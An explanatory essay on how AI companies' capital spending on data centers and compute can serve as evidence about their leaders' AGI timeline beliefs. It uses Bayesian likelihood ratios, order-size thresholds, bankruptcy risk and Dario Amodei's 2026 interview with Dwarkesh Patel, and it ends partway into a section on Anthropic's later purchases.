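# Investment choices that would distinguish short from long AGI expectations

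## Short and long AGI expectations, and what companies spend on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The companies trying to build it predict different arrival dates. Outsiders have reason to discount all of them, since a chief executive who predicts AGI within two years may sincerely expect it or may be raising money. Spending is harder to fake, because building too many or too few data centers is costly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, counts capital investment among the forecasting inputs with real predictive signal because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

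Forecast dates also depend on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the meaning above. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, prefers the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners and can work through the same computer interfaces as people. He discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, used the stricter test of machines outperforming humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Wording may explain some of that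 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

### Four beliefs a company might hold

A short expectation is the belief that AGI will arrive within about three years. Someone who holds it expects AI to take over whole jobs while servers bought today are still running, and will want a lot of computing power in place by then.

Steady scaling is the belief that AI capability and revenue will keep growing on trend, with AGI a decade or more away. This belief is compatible with optimistic revenue forecasts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that he expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud unit, to rise 40 percent in each of the next two years and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).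 AWS now sells at a rate of $184 billion a year (Amazon, 2026). Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 40 percent a year over five years, or about 18 percent a year over ten. Someone who thinks AGI is decades off could accept the slower rate.

Slow diffusion is the belief that AGI may come soon but that its revenue will follow only years later. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months later than startups do, even though it is easy to install, because lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to agree first. A cure for a disease would spread more slowly still, since someone has to manufacture the drug and take it through regulators. Amodei thought the big revenue might come one or two years after the technology, and he allowed for a lag of up to five years, though he doubted it would take that long.

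The remaining possibility is that AI demand falls, and customers want less computing power than companies have already built or ordered. Cheaper models, a recession or disappointing products could cause this. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with their investment. Executives can fear a slump whenever they expect AGI to arrive. For example, an executive can give AGI even odds of arriving by 2029 and still worry that customers will cut their AI budgets in 2027.

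Most decision-makers probably hold a mixture of short and long expectations. Amodei expects the technology to arrive soon but is openly uncertain about how fast it will spread, which gives him reasons both to buy more and to buy less.

### Who decides, and with whose money

Chief executives do most of the public talking about AGI and superintelligence. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on progress toward "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". Finance chiefs tend to talk about customers. When Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its budget in April 2026, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, cited "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources" (Fortune, 2026). (Compute means computing power.) She also pointed to Google Cloud's $462 billion backlog of signed but unfilled orders. The investor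 and blogger Charles Fitzgerald counts how often the word "superintelligence" comes up when the big companies report results. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) recorded zero mentions for Amazon and Google in October 2026. That is thin evidence about what either company's leaders privately expect, because earnings calls are aimed at shareholders who want to hear about sales.

Boards of directors approve the budgets. Lenders set the terms on which a company can borrow, and their concerns are narrower than the chief executive's. A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, so it cares far more about bad outcomes than about how large the gains could be. In July 2026 analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and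 Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Shareholders can sell their shares. Alphabet's fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, which combined record spending with earnings and revenue below forecasts, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

A company's spending plan is a compromise among people who may disagree about AGI. A chief executive who expects AGI soon may win approval for only part of the spending they want, and a finance chief who doubts AGI will happen at all may still approve a data center because customers have already ordered the capacity.

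Companies differ in how much they depend on outside funding. The hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies, namely Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Most of them own large businesses that made money long before the AI boom. Google Search alone brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon reported operating income of $28.1 billion. Such companies can buy a lot of hardware with their own earnings, and if AI disappoints, they still have businesses such as retail or advertising.

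AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025, by Amodei's account, but a lab has to pay for training its next model before that model earns anything. It therefore depends on investors, who want to see sales. Amodei said no lab puts all its computing power into research because a lab without revenue couldn't raise money or sign deals for the next year's computing power.

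The two groups' accounts overlap, which makes it harder to infer beliefs from them. Labs mostly reserve space in data centers that other companies own, and the owners record the spending. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 budget partly on its commitments to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with five. Some of the spending that seems to show Amazon's confidence in AI is therefore for capacity that labs have already ordered.

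### Capex, commitments, leases and depreciation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Wages and electricity bills are operating expenses, which reduce profit immediately. A company pays for capex at the start, but the cost reduces reported profit gradually through depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the price over the asset's expected working life. Alphabet told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centers seven to 40. If it spends $6 billion on servers, reported profit falls by roughly $1 billion a year for six years.

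A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as chips or electricity. It doesn't appear in capex until the goods arrive, but the buyer usually can't cancel without paying. These contracts have become very large. Fitzgerald quotes a figure of $924 billion for Alphabet at the end of September 2026, between four and five times its planned capex for the whole year.

A company that leases a data center pays the owner to use it for a fixed term, and often signs before the building exists. Alphabet had a further $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Companies count leases differently when they report capex. Wachter and Wachter compared the filings and found that Microsoft includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, while Meta adds the principal it repays on them and Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report the cash-flow figure.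 When a hyperscaler rents capacity from a smaller specialist such as CoreWeave, the rent is an operating expense, not capex. Headline capex therefore leaves out part of what these companies have promised to pay for AI.

### From order to working data center

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models or run trained ones, usually to serve customers, which is called inference. The industry measures sites by electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is on that scale. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the site costs $32 billion for construction and computing equipment and takes around two years to build.

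The developer of a data center first needs land, permits and a source of power. Builders then clear the site, put up the shell, and install the cooling and electrical equipment, the racks of chips and the network. Epoch AI dates these steps from satellite images and permits, and assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and the first working servers. Across the sites it tracks, going from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power takes between 1 and 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years, so a buyer in a hurry can sometimes beat the usual schedule.

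Lead times differ across other parts of the chain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips in quantity takes about half a year, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. A data center can be finished before it has electricity, because the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets while the average wait for power is four years, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Some developers avoid this wait by generating their own electricity. The plan for the Abilene site was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

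The whole path from ordering a site to switching it on takes roughly one to two years. A company that orders a new site in December 2026 will probably switch it on in 2028, which is uncomfortably close to when someone with a short expectation thinks AGI will arrive. Much of the capex in a company's accounts for any given quarter therefore follows from decisions managers made a year or more earlier, when their expectations may have been different.

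### What the companies spent in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84 percent more than a year before. The table shows each company's spending that quarter beside its guidance, the forecast it gives investors for the full year.

| Company | Capex, third quarter 2026 | 2026 guidance, as of January | 2026 guidance, as of October |
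|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this is AI spending. Amazon's budget also pays for robots and satellites, and AWS accounted for about $51 billion of its $78.7 billion. The numbers can also change without a company changing its mind. Microsoft's October forecast was $5 billion lower than its July one, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the difference to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said demand still exceeded supply.

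Wachter and Wachter put the capex of the same four companies plus Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. The 2026 forecast is about 2.4 percent of American GDP, while spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at roughly 1.5 percent. The comparison is loose because the companies' totals are worldwide. The spending has already pushed quarterly free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) below zero at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

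Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion together, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for their five. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who counts tech infrastructure spending more broadly and reports an expected $1.2 trillion.

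### What lab leaders predict

Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of the top AI labs place AGI one to four years away, while central estimates from prediction markets fall in the 2030s. In the February 2026 interview, Amodei gave a "country of geniuses" a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years and said he had a 50/50 hunch that it would take only one to three. He also said he found it hard to see a world without trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030.

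Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power, since its caution seemed to him to suit a company with more moderate timelines. Amodei answered that a lab can go bankrupt if it misjudges by even a year when revenue will arrive. Patel thought the purchasing plan was sensible but would suit someone who expected to wait ten years for trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied that this was "just not my view."

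## How a capital decision can count as evidence about a belief

Patel and Amodei disagreed about whether Anthropic's cautious purchasing plan fits a belief that AGI is near. To settle a dispute like this, an outsider has to work out how much a purchase should change their view of what the buyer believes.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

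posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the outsider's odds before seeing what the company did, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the action if the company's leaders hold a short expectation, divided by its probability if they expect steady scaling.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's leaders expect AGI soon and an 80 percent chance that they expect steady scaling. The company then announces a large data center budget. Leaders who expect AGI soon would do this with probability 0.9, and leaders who expect steady scaling would do it with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the odds that the leaders expect AGI soon from 0.25 to 0.32. The outsider's probability rises only from 20 percent to about 24 percent, so the announcement is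 weak evidence.

Now suppose the company contracts for far more computing power than its customers have ordered. Perhaps 40 percent of leaders with a short expectation would do this, compared with 10 percent of those who expect steady scaling. The ratio is 4, so the odds that the leader has a short expectation rise from 0.25 to 1, or a probability of 50 percent. Most leaders with a short expectation wouldn't take this step, but it is still informative because it is much rarer among those who expect steady scaling.

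The same arithmetic applies when a company never adopts the large budget. The ratio is then 0.1/0.3, because 10 percent of leaders with a short expectation and 30 percent of the others would hold back.

| Action | Probability under short expectation | Probability under steady scaling | Outsider's 20% becomes, if the company acts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center budget | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% | 8% |
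| Computing power far beyond orders | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 14% |

These probabilities are judgments, since nobody has a record of past companies whose private AGI beliefs are known. The formula doesn't include the price of the action, so if a company would have spent $200 billion under either belief, the ratio is one and the outsider's estimate should not change. Such a decision is a robust choice, meaning one that makes sense under most beliefs about timelines. The result is also only an estimate of what the leaders believe. An outsider who becomes 50 percent sure that executives expect AGI soon still has to judge how much the executives know about when AGI will arrive.

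### Beliefs, payoffs and constraints

Revealed preference is economists' term for inferring what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson developed the method in the 1930s and 1940s to study shoppers. An economist who sees what one person buys at different prices and incomes can work out limits on what that person would buy in other circumstances. This works when shoppers know what they are getting. An executive ordering a data center doesn't know what it will deliver, so an observer has to infer both the executive's beliefs and their goals from the same order.

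*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game to show how badly inferences from choices can go wrong. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. But suppose a selfish player has $100 to split and thinks the chance of acceptance equals the percentage offered. Offering $10 gives a 10 percent chance of keeping $90, worth $9 on average. Offering $50 gives a 50 percent chance of keeping $50, worth $25 on average, and no other offer does better. Manski combined two sets of preferences, selfish and fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about acceptance, and four of the six resulting players offered exactly half.

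A data center order adds a third unknown, which is whether the company could have bought more. Three things could explain why Anthropic didn't, and the purchase alone can't show which is right. Its leaders might privately expect AGI later than they say. They might expect AGI soon but think the revenue will come too late to cover the bills. Or more computing power might not have been available, and Amodei did tell Patel that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of it by mid-2027.

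The payoff is especially hard to determine because AGI might change what money is worth. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) illustrates the general problem with a wife offered bets on whether her husband will recover. If money would mean little to her without him, she may prefer a bet that pays out when he recovers, even if she thinks he probably won't. Similarly, an executive who thinks that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the economy might buy a data center even if they think it probably won't pay off, while one who thinks money will matter much less after AGI might pass up a bet they expect to win. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the formal result that any belief between zero and one can explain any set of choices over bets, given suitable payoffs.

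The usual ways to separate people's beliefs from how much they value money are to assume that money is worth the same in every outcome or to collect evidence other than choices. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this as a trade-off that economists haven't settled. Manski favors asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. Some lab leaders give probabilities, such as Amodei's 50/50 hunch about one to three years. But a lab leader who is raising money has an obvious reason to sound confident, whereas survey respondents have little reason to mislead a researcher about their job prospects. Some spending may also be meant to impress investors.

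### Would the decision change if AGI came five years later?

For each decision, an outsider can still ask whether the company would have decided differently if its leaders had expected AGI to arrive five years later. If not, the likelihood ratio is close to one. If so, the outsider can then ask what else might have produced the same decision.

An ordinary server purchase shows how to apply this. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, gives a simplified payback condition. Each year's AI revenue has to cover the purchase price divided by the years of useful life, plus running costs, plus the cost of the capital invested. For example, $6 billion of servers that last six years, with running costs of $1 billion a year and capital that costs 10 percent a year, must bring in $2.6 billion a year. If customers have signed contracts for $3 billion a year,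 the purchase pays whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2033. If they have signed for only $2 billion, the company must expect another $0.6 billion a year. AGI in 2028 could bring that in, but AGI in 2033 would arrive when the servers were near the end of their working lives. The company might also expect to make up the difference with more ordinary customers.

A total budget mixes purchases that would be worthwhile without early AGI with purchases that would not, so the last few purchases are more informative than the total. Suppose a company can build up to four data centers at $10 billion each, and each would earn $30 billion if AGI arrives by 2029. If it doesn't, their earnings would differ, because the company has a limited number of reliable customers.

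| Data center | Earnings if AGI doesn't arrive by 2029 | Lowest probability of AGI by 2029 that justifies building |
|---|---|---|
| A | $12 billion | 0% |
| B | $8 billion | 9% |
| C | $4 billion | 23% |
| D | $0 | 33% |

C is worth building only if p, the probability of AGI by 2029, satisfies 30p + 4(1 − p) ≥ 10, which means p must be at least 23 percent. If the company builds A, B and C but not D, its leaders apparently put p between 23 and 33 percent. Nearly all of that information comes from the decisions on C and D. A accounts for a third of the $30 billion total, but the company would have built it even if its leaders thought AGI was impossible.

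The estimate depends on the assumed payoffs. If each data center would earn $60 billion after AGI, the same choices imply a probability between 11 and 17 percent. If the company's lenders refused to finance more than $30 billion, its failure to build D is uninformative, and the outsider can conclude only that the probability is at least 23 percent (or 11 percent with the larger payoff). Expected value is a belief multiplied by a payoff, so choices can determine the product quite precisely while revealing little about either factor. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds the same difficulty in statistical models of choice.

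Real companies don't publish a table like this one. The nearest public equivalent is a change in plans, such as Amazon's decision to raise its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion. An outsider would want to know what the extra $20 billion buys and whether a customer had already ordered it. Even then, a change can have ordinary causes, such as the late deliveries that led Microsoft to lower its forecast.

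### Several choices with one cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many small clues can overstate the evidence if the clues are not independent. Suppose a company borrows heavily, stops buying back its own shares, and starts renting servers it would once have bought. An outsider judges each action to be twice as likely under short AGI expectations as under long ones. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which would raise a 20 percent probability of short expectations to 67 percent.

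That multiplication is valid only if the actions are independent once the company's belief is fixed. Among companies whose leaders hold the same view of AGI, those that borrow must be no more likely than the rest to stop buybacks. This condition fails when a company runs short of cash, because it will tend to take all three actions whatever its leaders think about AGI. Once an outsider knows about the shortage, the actions add almost no evidence, and the remaining evidence depends on whether a short expectation makes a shortage more likely. If it makes a shortage twice as likely, the probability that the company has a short expectation rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, not to the 67 percent that multiplication gives. If the company ran short because it was filling ordinary customer orders, the probability should stay near 20 percent.

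*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026) notes that Google had $165 billion of cash flow in 2025 and planned AI capex of $185 billion for 2026, which puts it under pressure to issue debt. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 2026 capex is forcing the hyperscalers as a group either to borrow at unprecedented levels or to redirect free cash flow. Google's borrowing, and any cut in what it pays shareholders, would therefore partly result from the same spending plan. An outsider who has already counted that plan as evidence of Google's beliefs should give them less weight as further evidence.

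It is safer to consider the actions one at a time and estimate how much more likely each is under a short expectation than a long one, given everything the outsider already knows. This helps identify actions that the common cause would discourage. A company that is short of cash but still pays extra to get its servers a year early provides stronger evidence than one that only borrows, because a cash shortage would explain the borrowing but would push the company to delay the servers.

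### Whether low investment is the stronger evidence

A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that low AI investment would be stronger evidence against near AGI than high investment is for it. The commenter compares investment to chess. If computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence that AGI wasn't imminent. But their ability to play it by 1996, when IBM had built Deep Blue, turned out to be weak evidence that AGI was close. The commenter thinks high investment is similarly weak evidence, because investors can have ordinary reasons to fund AI.

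Another commenter, replying to *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, objects that updating has to be "at least somewhat symmetrical", so someone who would expect AGI later after a market collapse should expect it sooner after extraordinary market growth.

Both are partly right. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out the relevant rule. The average of an outsider's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal their belief beforehand. So if one result would raise the probability, the opposite result must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. In the example of the large data center budget, the outsider should have expected the company to announce one with probability 0.74 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7). An announcement raises their estimate from 20 to about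 24 percent, while no announcement, which has a probability of 0.26, lowers it to about 8 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out.

The asymmetry therefore holds only for actions that companies would probably take anyway, and it reverses for rare ones. Signing for computing power far beyond orders raises the outsider's estimate by 30 points, while not signing lowers it by only six. The argument is sound for total AI investment if high totals are common under steady scaling, as they could be if demand for today's products is strong enough. A reply in the same thread as the chess comment made a similar point about share prices: models that made most office workers much more productive could be extremely valuable without being able to do all human work. The commenter on the other side accepted this as a possibility but thought the gap between such models and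 AGI was small. If that is right, companies that spend because they expect such models are close to betting on AGI, and high spending is better evidence than the chess analogy implies.

The rule also explains why each new record in AI spending is now such weak evidence. Investors already expect the hyperscalers to spend around $1 trillion in 2027, so an outsider's beliefs should already reflect that figure. An unexpected cut to half that amount would be much stronger evidence.

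Slow diffusion is the hardest case for the asymmetry argument. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks its revenue will lag by years might buy less than someone who expects steady scaling, with revenue arriving on trend. Suppose the first person approves the large budget with probability 0.5, while someone who expects both AGI and its revenue soon approves it with probability 0.9. If a quarter of the leaders with short expectations also expect slow diffusion, the overall probability of approval under a short expectation falls from 0.9 to 0.8. An outsider who sees that a leader hasn't approved the budget then lowers their estimate that the leader has a short expectation from 20 percent to 14, instead of to 8. If half of them expect slow diffusion, the probability of approval falls to 0.7, the same as under steady scaling, and the outsider's estimate stays at 20 percent whether or not the leader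 approves the budget.

Anthropic is the obvious real example. Amodei told Patel that if its revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a company that bought $1 trillion a year of computing power on that assumption would go bankrupt if revenue came in at $800 billion, so Amodei said the sensible plan was to buy enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions. This is also what one would expect from uncertainty alone. The developers of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, expect doubts about returns to hold investment below the level a planner with perfect foresight would choose. (The model has one planner investing on behalf of society, so it leaves out rivalry between labs.)

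Patel reasonably replied that a lab wouldn't need to wait for slow customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want the geniuses in the data center, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the lab could put them to work on AI research. Amodei conceded that buying $1 trillion of computing power a year instead of $300 billion would bring some gain, but did not think it worth the risk of bankruptcy. How well slow diffusion explains a small budget therefore depends on whether a lab could profit from using AGI itself before its customers adopt it. If it could, low spending by a lab that can get both money and chips would be evidence that the lab does not expect AGI soon.

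Investment also affects AGI regardless of what anyone believes. The reply that asked for symmetry separates finance as an indicator of AGI from finance as an input to it. If funding collapsed, labs couldn't pay for the next round of training, and AGI would probably come later even if everyone still believed in it. The collapse might have an unrelated cause, such as export controls on rare earths or trouble in Taiwan. Slow diffusion makes low investment a weaker indicator, but it doesn't replace the lost money. So the asymmetry argument is stronger as a claim about the arrival of AGI than as a claim about what executives believe.

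### Investment as an implicit forecast

In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues treat spending by the largest technology firms as an implicit forecast, under the heading "the market weight signal". This evidence is indirect, whereas surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power try to estimate AGI dates directly. Their main argument is the scale of the spending. Cyc, a knowledge base that was the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, received roughly $500 million over a decade, while the review put current spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. The four companies' plans for 2026 are now more than twice that.

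The scale of this boom sets it apart from earlier ones, but it bears on AGI expectations only if a company expecting steady growth would have spent much less. The review's caveats give reasons to doubt that it would have, including competition. A firm may spend because falling behind a rival that reaches transformative AI first would be catastrophic, even if its leaders think AGI is unlikely to come soon. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes a more ordinary threat, in which hyperscaler capex is partly defensive because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose its business customers and its partnerships with AI labs. Defensive spending makes a large budget more likely under steady scaling, which moves the likelihood ratio toward one. Four hyperscalers raising their budgets together also shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence, since some of them are responding to the others.

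Sarma and colleagues also warn that the firms investing the most often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their forecasts and budgets reinforce each other and can't serve as independent confirmation. They add that the hyperscalers hold a great deal of capital and have few comparably attractive places to put it. Such companies could build data centers even with fairly modest hopes for AI.

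Some of the models that now place AGI in the 2030s also depend on spending, because they project trends in computing power and hardware investment. When hyperscalers spend more than those models assumed, the projected dates move earlier and the market signal looks stronger. Both changes come from the same spending, so they aren't independent evidence that AGI will arrive sooner.

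## Why high total AI spending fits many timelines

A company has to order computing power before it knows how much its customers will want. The right order size depends on the cost of compute and the revenue it can bring in, as well as on the company's forecast, so two companies that disagree about AGI can place the same order.

### Ordering before demand is known

Suppose a unit of compute costs c for a year. It earns r if customers use it and nothing if they don't. (If the company could find other work for idle units, over-ordering would cost it less.) The company has already ordered some units and is considering one more. That unit costs c for certain but earns r only if demand is high enough to need it, which has probability p. The unit is worth buying when:

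p × r > c, or equivalently p > c/r

The company should keep adding compute as long as the chance that the next unit finds a customer is above c/r, the unit's cost divided by the revenue it earns if sold. If that revenue is twice the cost, the chance must be above 50 percent. If it is four times the cost, the chance only has to be above 25 percent.

Suppose two companies both think demand will be 100, 300 or 1,000 units, where 1,000 represents a world in which AI soon takes over whole jobs. One company leans toward steady scaling and the other toward AGI arriving soon.

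| Demand | Company leaning toward steady scaling | Company leaning toward a short expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 30% | 20% |
| 300 units | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000 units | 20% | 35% |

Both companies are sure to need the first 100 units. They will need the next 200 if demand is 300 or 1,000, which has a probability of 70 percent for the first company and 80 percent for the second. They will need the last 700 only if demand reaches 1,000. Comparing these probabilities with the threshold gives each company's best order.

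| Revenue per dollar of compute | Threshold | Order, leaning toward steady scaling | Order, leaning toward a short expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 91% | 100 | 100 |
| $1.30 | 77% | 100 | 300 |
| $2 | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| $4 | 25% | 300 | 1,000 |
| $6 | 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The orders differ only when the threshold falls between the two companies' probabilities. At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, both order 300 units, even though one company considers the highest demand almost twice as likely as the other does. At $6, both order 1,000, so a large order may show only that compute is very profitable.

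Real margins are close to the point where the two companies would place the same order. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic made $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute, which gives a threshold of 48 percent, and both companies would order 300 units. But this average includes compute for research, and an extra unit that only served customers could earn more. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a lab uses half its compute for training, and the other half earns three times what it costs. If all the extra capacity served customers at that rate, the threshold would be 33 percent, and the company with the short expectation would be barely willing to order 1,000 units. If half of it went to training, each extra dollar would earn only $1.50,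 and both companies would order 300. Outsiders usually can't see how a company plans to use the extra capacity.

### How the risk of bankruptcy shrinks the order

The c/r rule suits a company that can absorb a bad year, as Google can, but an AI lab may not survive one. Suppose the company that leans toward short timelines has no savings, earns $4 of revenue per dollar of compute, and orders 1,000 units. If demand is only 100 units, it owes 1,000c and takes in 400c. Its owners then lose the business and its future profits, which might be worth 2,100c, a little under three years of expected profit from ordering 300 units.

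The company could safely order 400 units, because it could pay for them even if demand were only 100. Ordering 1,000 instead would add 240c to its expected profit, but it would also create a 20 percent chance of losing a business worth 2,100c, an expected loss of 420c. So it should order 400. To justify ordering 1,000, it would need to put the probability of the highest demand above 42.5 percent. Without the risk of losing the business, the threshold would be 25 percent.

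The company leaning toward steady scaling still orders 300. Without the risk of bankruptcy, the two companies would order 300 and 1,000, which an outsider could easily tell apart. With that risk, they order 300 and 400, a gap that a small difference in margins or savings could also produce.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy a trillion dollars of compute

Amodei described a similar calculation when Patel asked him in February 2026 why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute. Anthropic had predicted AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Patel thought this contradicted Amodei's recent comment to another interviewer that Anthropic was scaling its compute more responsibly than its competitors. He thought such an AI would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it should want the biggest data center they could get.

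Amodei worried about how soon revenue would follow the technology. In early 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion, he had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. A company that expected two more years of tenfold growth could order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

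Amodei's $800 billion example is more pessimistic than his own account of the business implies. In his stylized lab, $100 billion of compute, including compute for training, supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion of revenue would need about $670 billion of compute, which it could still pay for if revenue came in at $800 billion. It could not pay that bill in his other two cases. Two years of fivefold growth from $10 billion would bring revenue to only $250 billion, and tenfold growth that arrived a year late would leave it at $100 billion.

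Anthropic had therefore bought enough for what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough for another two years of tenfold growth. He thought the company would get into financial trouble only if things went quite badly, partly because its business customers are less fickle than consumers. He also had the impression that some competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. If he is right, a rival's larger order could reflect careless planning rather than a belief that AGI is closer.

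Patel then asked about timing. Human wages come to about $50 trillion a year, and he thought that if AGI was one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Amodei answered for the whole industry, which he estimated was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that amount each year. At that rate it would build about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 additions would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which he told Patel was exactly what Patel had predicted. His cost estimate may have been slightly low. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, described a deal in which Anthropic would pay the cloud company Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts, or about $16 billion a year per gigawatt.

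The industry's growth is weak evidence of Amodei's own beliefs, though, because threefold growth was already the trend when he spoke, and a person who expected steady scaling would have projected the same numbers. Patel pointed out that he had asked about Anthropic, and guessed that if it also tripled its compute each year, it would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028 and pay about $100 billion a year for them. Amodei said those numbers were too small but wouldn't give his own.

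Patel still thought the plan made sense only for someone who expected AGI to be hard and a long way off, such as ten years away. Amodei replied that on the slowest path he found plausible, a country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

Amodei's plan is consistent with his stated beliefs, since a lab that expects trillions in revenue in 2029 and fears bankruptcy would first buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions. But as Patel pointed out, a lab that expects trillions in 2036 might buy the same amount, so we can't tell from the order alone which date a lab expects.

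### What Anthropic bought afterwards

Anthropic's revenue soon grew faster than the path that Amodei had thought too risky to buy for. Fortune (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have reached only about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter.

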